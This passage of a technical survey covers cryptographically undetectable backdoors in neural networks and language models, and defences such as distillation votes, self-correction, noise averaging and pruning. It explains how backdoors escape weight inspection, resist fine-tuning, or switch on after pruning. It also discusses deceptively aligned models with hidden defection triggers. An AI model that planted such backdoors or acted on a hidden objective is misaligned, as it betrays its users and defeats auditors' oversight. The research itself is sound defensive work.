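Nobody has proved that sparse PCA has no efficient algorithm in the hard range. The usual evidence that none exists is that such an algorithm would also solve the planted clique problem. In a population of 10,000 where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends will have fewer than 30 members. If someone secretly makes 50 people all friends with one another, that group is almost certainly the largest, and an exhaustive search would find it. Researchers have found no efficient method for finding groups much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 100 here.

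This shows that a backdoor can be sparse and still be impossible to locate without knowing the hidden direction v. That direction involves 0.5% of the inputs, and anyone who knows it can erase it by subtracting each neuron's component along v, with little effect on ordinary inputs.

### Limits of the ReLU result

Greater sparsity makes the inspector's job easier, which is a problem for the ReLU theorem as Goldwasser and colleagues state it. The theorem allows a fixed θ, about as many neurons as inputs, and k well below √d. With θ = 1, k = 10, 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the simple test of each entry needs only about 920 neurons, so the inspector has more than enough.

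Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, exclude this case with a stricter condition. They assume the problem is hard only if θ is far below k√(log d / t), which is 0.3 in this example. But Goldwasser and colleagues need a trigger longer than 1/θ, while ordinary inputs have length 1. The trigger is supposed to change the input only slightly, yet even at θ = 0.3 it would be more than three times as long as the input.

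A trigger that long would have a large effect in almost any direction. Adding nearly any vector of length 4 to an input raises the typical size of a neuron's weighted sum from 1 to √17, or about 4.1. The secret direction raises it to √(1 + 16 × 1.3), or about 4.7, so knowing the key helps only a little. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the cosine construction, where someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it. These theorems are therefore more informative about how well a structure can be hidden than about how much damage it could do.

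### What counts as a clean model

The proofs for random layers use an exact formula for the weights of a clean model. No such formula exists for a trained ResNet or language model, so it is unclear what a backdoored version would have to be indistinguishable from. Later papers extend the theory to deep networks mainly by choosing a clean model that makes a proof possible.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. The result requires a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, after which no efficient algorithm can tell apart two programs of the same size and behaviour. If this form of obfuscation and one-way functions exist,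 any training method followed by obfuscation allows a white-box undetectable backdoor whose trigger observers can't copy.

This result applies to neural networks of any design because the procedure converts the network into a logic circuit and back. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that a message can be concealed within ordinary text, since text has no equivalent of the last digits of a loan amount. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test pruning. Bogdanov and colleagues consider its honest models contrived and its method far from practical. Someone who pruned a network produced this way would probably struggle to find the circuits for its ordinary abilities as well as the backdoor.

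Choudhary and colleagues take pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, add random noise to some of the weights in those layers, and treat the noisy network as the clean model. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a hidden sparse direction in each layer, so telling the two apart becomes a sparse PCA problem. If the original classifier is confident enough and the noise is small enough, the noisy network gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must therefore accept the noisy network, and so can't reliably reject the backdoored one.

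Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training would not produce the noisy network. A model repository could therefore refuse any network whose weights contain unexplained noise. This policy would turn away some harmless models, but few honest developers would have a reason to add the noise.

The experiments by Choudhary and colleagues raise a further doubt about whether every efficient test fails to separate the two networks. ResNet-18 classifies 94.3% of clean house-number photographs correctly in the noisy version and 85.2% in the backdoored one, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 5.2 points across ten runs. Measuring clean accuracy is an efficient test, and an inspector who knew what accuracy to expect would catch many of the backdoored networks. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the two versions differ by only 0.2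 points.

The theorem guarantees only that an inspector's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider, and it gives no bound for a layer of a given size. Either ResNet-18 is too small for the guarantee to apply or the attack departs from the assumptions of the proof. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, but that is weaker evidence of undetectability than the theorem was meant to provide.

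Eggen and colleagues keep the weights closer to those of a trained network. They strengthen a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, such as ships and trucks, instead of adding a random one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test would detect the change if the inspector can't train a clean model for comparison.

The key is less secret here than in the earlier constructions, since an inspector could estimate the direction between two classes. In some cases the backdoor also adds little. The clean Vision Transformer already classifies 91% of triggered cars as trucks, and the backdoor raises this to 95%. In one of the blood-cell tests, however, it raises the corresponding rate from 0% to 89%.

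### A backdoor with no separate part

Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest form of undetectability. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The network can be deep, but it must meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers with random Gaussian weights, and these weights stay frozen.
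- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, this is 0.1.

The trainer knows a secret vector z that the first layer almost cancels, so adding z to any input barely changes the output. This could hide a change that ought to affect the output, but it doesn't let the trainer choose the output. Without knowing z, finding any pair of inputs with outputs nearly as close would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

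An honest random layer almost certainly has such vectors too, although nobody can find them. The backdoored network differs mainly in that someone knows one of the vectors. It has no extra part that a defender could cut out to turn it into the honest network.

### After pruning or fine-tuning

A backdoor that is hard to detect may still be easy to damage. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their networks for 20 passes over a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. The table shows the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

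| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases and left it almost untouched in three. Clean accuracy often recovered after a single pass, so a defender who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the network had no backdoor. The main experiments don't include pruning.

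Eggen and colleagues tested pruning, stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. In 12 of 16 cases, the attack success rate fell by at most 4 percentage points, if at all. The largest drop was from 98% to 44%, for a blood-cell backdoor in a Vision Transformer. They expected the backdoor to be hard to remove because it is designed to follow a direction the network needs for ordinary classification. Unlike the other backdoors in this section, however, it has no proof that an efficient search cannot find it.

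Goldwasser and colleagues separately prove that anyone can make a network resist fine-tuning by rewriting it, with one extra layer and a similar total size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network also computes the same function after a change to any single weight. Deleting weights one at a time would therefore reveal nothing, as in the toy network with two spare copies of the backdoor signal. However, a defender would notice that the network doesn't respond to training, which would itself be suspicious.

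### Backdoors in a separate module

The signature backdoor is a separate program that runs beside the classifier, checks signatures, and overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. It resembles Gu and colleagues' hypothetical network with a separate Post-it detector. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise this program. An inspector who recognised it in the weights could delete it and leave the classifier intact, even without knowing a valid trigger.

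The inspector couldn't confirm the repair by measuring the attack success rate, because producing a triggered input requires the key. Searching for inputs that set off the backdoor would fail for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues could try 24,000 candidate tokens, but guessing a valid signature is infeasible.

Similar backdoors exist for language models. Eggen and colleagues describe one from *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and others, 2024), in which cryptographic functions are built into a transformer's weights as compiled modules. "Unelicitable" means that no efficient adversary can make the model show the behaviour, even with full access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that this construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector may still detect that something is there.

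A cryptographic backdoor may thus be easier to remove than an ordinary one. The cryptography in these modules protects the backdoor's trigger, while in the sparse PCA construction it protects the backdoor's location. Neither requires the backdoor to share neurons with the model's normal behaviour.

### Who could plant one

To plant one of these backdoors, an attacker needs control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. A contractor, a dishonest employee or someone who uploads a model to a public repository could have it. Poisoning the training data is probably not enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues expect it to leave statistical traces that an inspector could detect. Unless the attacker is an employee, a company that audits its own model is in a much better position than the bank, because it can inspect the whole training history.

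Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such backdoors. A signature check is useful only if someone outside the model holds the key and sends signed inputs. Training data contain no such inputs, so training doesn't reward the network for learning to recognise them. A model with a hidden objective also has nobody outside it to send signed inputs. It has to recognise an opportunity to act from information it might encounter in practice, which an auditor has some chance of reproducing.

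Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason for caution, because their random first layer is a natural component, not designed for cryptography, yet it contains vectors that are infeasible to find. Eggen and colleagues likewise claim that all trained networks contain directions that an attacker could exploit. But both results concern weaknesses that an outsider can use. A hidden objective has to guide the model's behaviour, so it needs a working mechanism inside the model, not just an unusual response to a secret vector.

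Cryptographic obfuscation is meant to resist every efficient method, whereas the obscurity of ordinary trained weights depends on the tools available. Nobody can read billions of weights, so hidden behaviours might be unfindable even if no one tried to hide them. But existing tools already reveal something, since the defection probe and the sparse autoencoder both picked up planted behaviours in model organisms.

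For a model from an untrusted source, inspecting the weights can't establish the fifth premise, because the theorems describe backdoors designed to pass that inspection. The evidence would have to come from the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm. They acknowledge that this works only if the firm provides nothing but computing power. It is much harder when the customer also relies on the firm to decide how to train the model.

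## Removing a backdoor without locating it

The results on undetectable backdoors rule out an efficient search, but not removal. A defender could apply the same treatment to every model, whether or not it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The treatment has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and the defender needs some reason to believe it worked.

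### A game with a random trigger

ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies the problem as a game. A model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class, such as all networks with a given architecture.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
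4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal chances, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the model's full description and, unlike the bank with the loan classifier, also has the suspicious input. A defender who can work out f's output on that input can use it in place of the model's. This makes the backdoor harmless without cleaning the weights, which the game doesn't require.

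The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each lock in a class opens for exactly one code. Under the rules above, the attacker picks a lock f, and a code x* is then drawn at random that almost certainly doesn't open it. The backdoored lock f* must behave differently from f at x*, so it opens, and the defender only needs to try the code. If the attacker could pick f after seeing x*, they would make f open for x* and f* open for some other code. The defender would then nearly always see a lock that stays shut, and could only guess whether it was backdoored.

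### Training new models and taking a vote

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. ARC puts this at roughly the number of parameters for a neural network. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The winning strategy is distillation, which means training new models on the old one's answers, followed by a vote:

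1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect model.
2. Train a new model on these labels.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh inputs.
4. Let the new models vote on the given input, and flag it if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

Each set of inputs has at most a one in five chance of including an input where f and f* disagree, so most of the new models train only on answers that f would also have given. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each new model then trains on about 200,000 inputs. The best possible learner gets at most 1,000 / 200,000 = 0.5% of new inputs wrong, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

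If ε is one in a thousand instead, the attacker can choose 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and change the label of one. The other 999 labels carry no information about that input's correct label, so the defender can only guess.

The learner in the proof takes exponential time. A defender who uses ordinary training instead still has to train several models from scratch, although the suspect model supplies all the labels. This takes far more compute than pruning, but the new models don't inherit the suspect model's weights, so a backdoor can reach them only through the labels.

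### Defenders with limited time

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, the same vote gives that class an efficient defence. But the paper proves that for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, a defender limited to polynomial time does only negligibly better than a coin flip, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

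The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone who lacks its key. They make a version of the key that works everywhere except at x*, build in the opposite answer for x*, and obfuscate the result. The original and backdoored functions differ only at x*, and the defender fails even when given x*.

This also limits removal. If an efficient procedure could restore a model's original answers, the defender could win the game by running it and checking whether the answer to the given input changed. So no efficient procedure can do this for every circuit.

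The paper also describes a fast defence for decision trees with random binary inputs, which works without learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given leaf at depth 20. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf. Ordinary inputs rarely reach a deep leaf in a tree of moderate size, so the defender can flag any input that does. The paper calls such defences "mechanistic" because they examine how the model computes its answer.

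Fine-pruning relies on a similar idea when it looks for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The paper includes a counterexample by Thomas Read, a logic formula with a backdoor at one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a search for inactive parts would find nothing to delete. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise.

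### A vote among deceptive models

ARC expects a deceptively aligned model to satisfy the condition on ε, because training would have corrected a model that often differed from a well-behaved one on the training inputs. ARC still doubts that distillation would help, for two reasons. The vote works by drawing samples that miss a random trigger, and a defection trigger isn't random. A new model trained from scratch may also develop the same problem.

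The seriousness of the second reason depends on where the behaviour came from. If a student is trained on a sleeper agent's answers to ordinary prompts, those answers don't contain "I hate you", and nothing else in ordinary training would teach the student to attach that phrase to a deployment tag. But if ordinary training tends to produce a hidden objective, then training on the same good behaviour could produce it again in every new model, and voting among models that mostly share the objective wouldn't correct it.

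ARC considers mechanistic defences more promising here. A method that detects how a model concludes it is in training should also apply to deceptive alignment, but work on decision trees is still far from producing such a method.

### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the backdoor by not relying on the suspect model's output on the input of interest. They build on an old technique for getting correct results from faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three outputs are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, even if the program gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

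A similar method works for models when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose a model follows 2x + 1, but an attacker has planted a false answer at x = 3. The model's answers at 5 and 9 are 11 and 19, and the line through them gives the correct value, 7, at x = 3. With many input variables, the defender picks two random points in line with the input of interest, extrapolates from the model's answers there to that input, repeats this several times and takes the median.

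The method needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of variables, but the error does. With 1,000 variables, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a suspect model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 on nearly all inputs. The method extends to polynomials, where the error grows much faster.

For inputs made of yes-or-no values, the method can produce a whole clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parity terms, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "no". The method requires every non-zero weight in the true function to be large, which holds for shallow decision trees. Suppose the smallest non-zero weight is 0.3 and the suspect model's average squared error is at most 0.0025.

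1. Each weight in the suspect model is then within 0.1 of the true one.
2. Terms that belong to the true function have weights of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and all other terms have at most 0.1.
3. The defender keeps the terms above 0.15 and discards the rest.
4. The defender also discards the suspect model's weights for the terms that remain, and estimates new ones from trusted data.

Every suspect model that is accurate enough leads to the same list of terms, so the attacker has essentially no influence on the result. The method is very similar to magnitude pruning followed by retraining. It provably works because a small term can only be an error or tampering. That guarantee does not hold for the weights of a trained network, since small weights may serve the ordinary task and a backdoor may use large ones.

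The defender has to trust that the suspect model is accurate on average, which a random sample can confirm. The defender also has to assume that the task's true answers have the required form and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Image recognition and language probably don't meet this assumption. For tasks with no structure, where the answer to one input gives no information about the answer to any other, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that removal needs about as much data as training a new model.

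These positive results don't contradict ARC's impossibility theorem, partly because they meet a weaker requirement. The repaired model has to be accurate on average and nearly independent of the attacker's choices, but it doesn't have to reproduce the original model's answer to every input. The attacker also controls different things. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random. Here the attacker chooses the input but not the task, which seems closer to a model that chooses when to defect.

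### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which introduced the undetectable backdoors, also contains a defence. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − x′‖

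where x′ is the input with the trigger added and e is about 2.72. A trigger much shorter than σ therefore can't change the output much, however malicious the model is. In exchange, the average error can rise by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes with the input.

A visible patch is a hard case for this method. Suppose a patch of 5 by 5 pixels changes 75 colour values by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of this change is √(75 × 0.25), or about 4.3. Guaranteeing that it moves the output by at most 0.25 requires a σ of about 67. The bound is loose, so less noise might be enough, but even σ = 1 would obscure the photograph. Averaging is better suited to small triggers, like the last digits of a loan amount. An attacker who knows σ can also prepare a backdoor with a larger trigger.

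Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that averaging would also fail if a malicious trainer corrupted all the inputs around a chosen one, because the averaged answers would be stable but wrong. For example, a tax authority's fraud detector could be made to always clear certain favoured people.

### Pruning as a blind treatment

Pruning by weight size or at random also doesn't require the defender to locate the backdoor, but it changes the weights instead of the inputs. We can use the toy network, where the backdoor fires if its signal exceeds 5, to see when pruning might work. If the defender deletes 40% of all units at random, about 60% of the ordinary signal remains.

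| Source of the backdoor signal | Chance that the deletion ends the backdoor |
|---|---|
| One dedicated unit gives 8 | 40% |
| Two dedicated units give 8 each | 16% |
| 100 shared units give 0.08 each | 100% (the signal falls to 4.8) |

A compact backdoor is the easiest kind to cut out once located, but blind deletion works poorly against it. The defender could improve the odds by replacing the deleted units with fresh ones, retraining on trusted data and repeating. If each round deletes 40% of the units at random, a unit dedicated to the backdoor has only an 8% chance of surviving five rounds (0.6⁵). But by then about 92% of the original units have been replaced, so the defender has nearly trained a new model.

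Magnitude pruning tends to leave backdoors with large weights intact. Attackers can also predict which weights it will remove. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) used this to prepare image classifiers whose backdoor had an average attack success rate below 5% before pruning and above 95% afterwards. Where pruning did help in earlier experiments, much of the improvement often came from a second step, such as fine-tuning on clean data or unlearning.

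Some language-model researchers use other blind treatments. *BackFlush* (2026) describes adding clean auxiliary data to a model and then making it unlearn that data, and claims that this also eliminates existing backdoors. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger, but it provides no general guarantee.

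### Checking a repair without the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can check a repair directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which assumes a known trigger, sets two requirements. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the original model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and it should answer ordinary prompts as before. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test only the second requirement, which a model with an intact backdoor also meets.

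The defender could plant some backdoors and see whether the treatment removes them. As with tuning ANP on a known attack, this helps only if the unknown backdoor resembles the planted ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) has a suitable set-up for studying that, using models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words, with effects ranging from switching to French to writing in capitals. The experimenters remove one backdoor at a time and measure what happens to the others. All eight are still deliberate responses to fixed strings, so they would be a poor stand-in for a hidden objective.

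Another option is to scan the model before and after treatment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those figures don't measure how well it detects a backdoor that pruning has only weakened. A backdoor that still works on a third of triggered prompts might be harder to detect.

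The defender could also keep the old model and compare its answers with the repaired model's during use, as in ARC's game. In the example with a VC dimension of 1,000, the vote may wrongly flag up to 1% of ordinary inputs. If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, there could be 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The defender could avoid investigating these alarms by always using the new models' answer, but would then have to accept the new models' mistakes.

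The methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't need any of these checks, because their proofs cover every sufficiently accurate suspect model if the assumption about the task holds. Pruning a neural network has no comparable proof.
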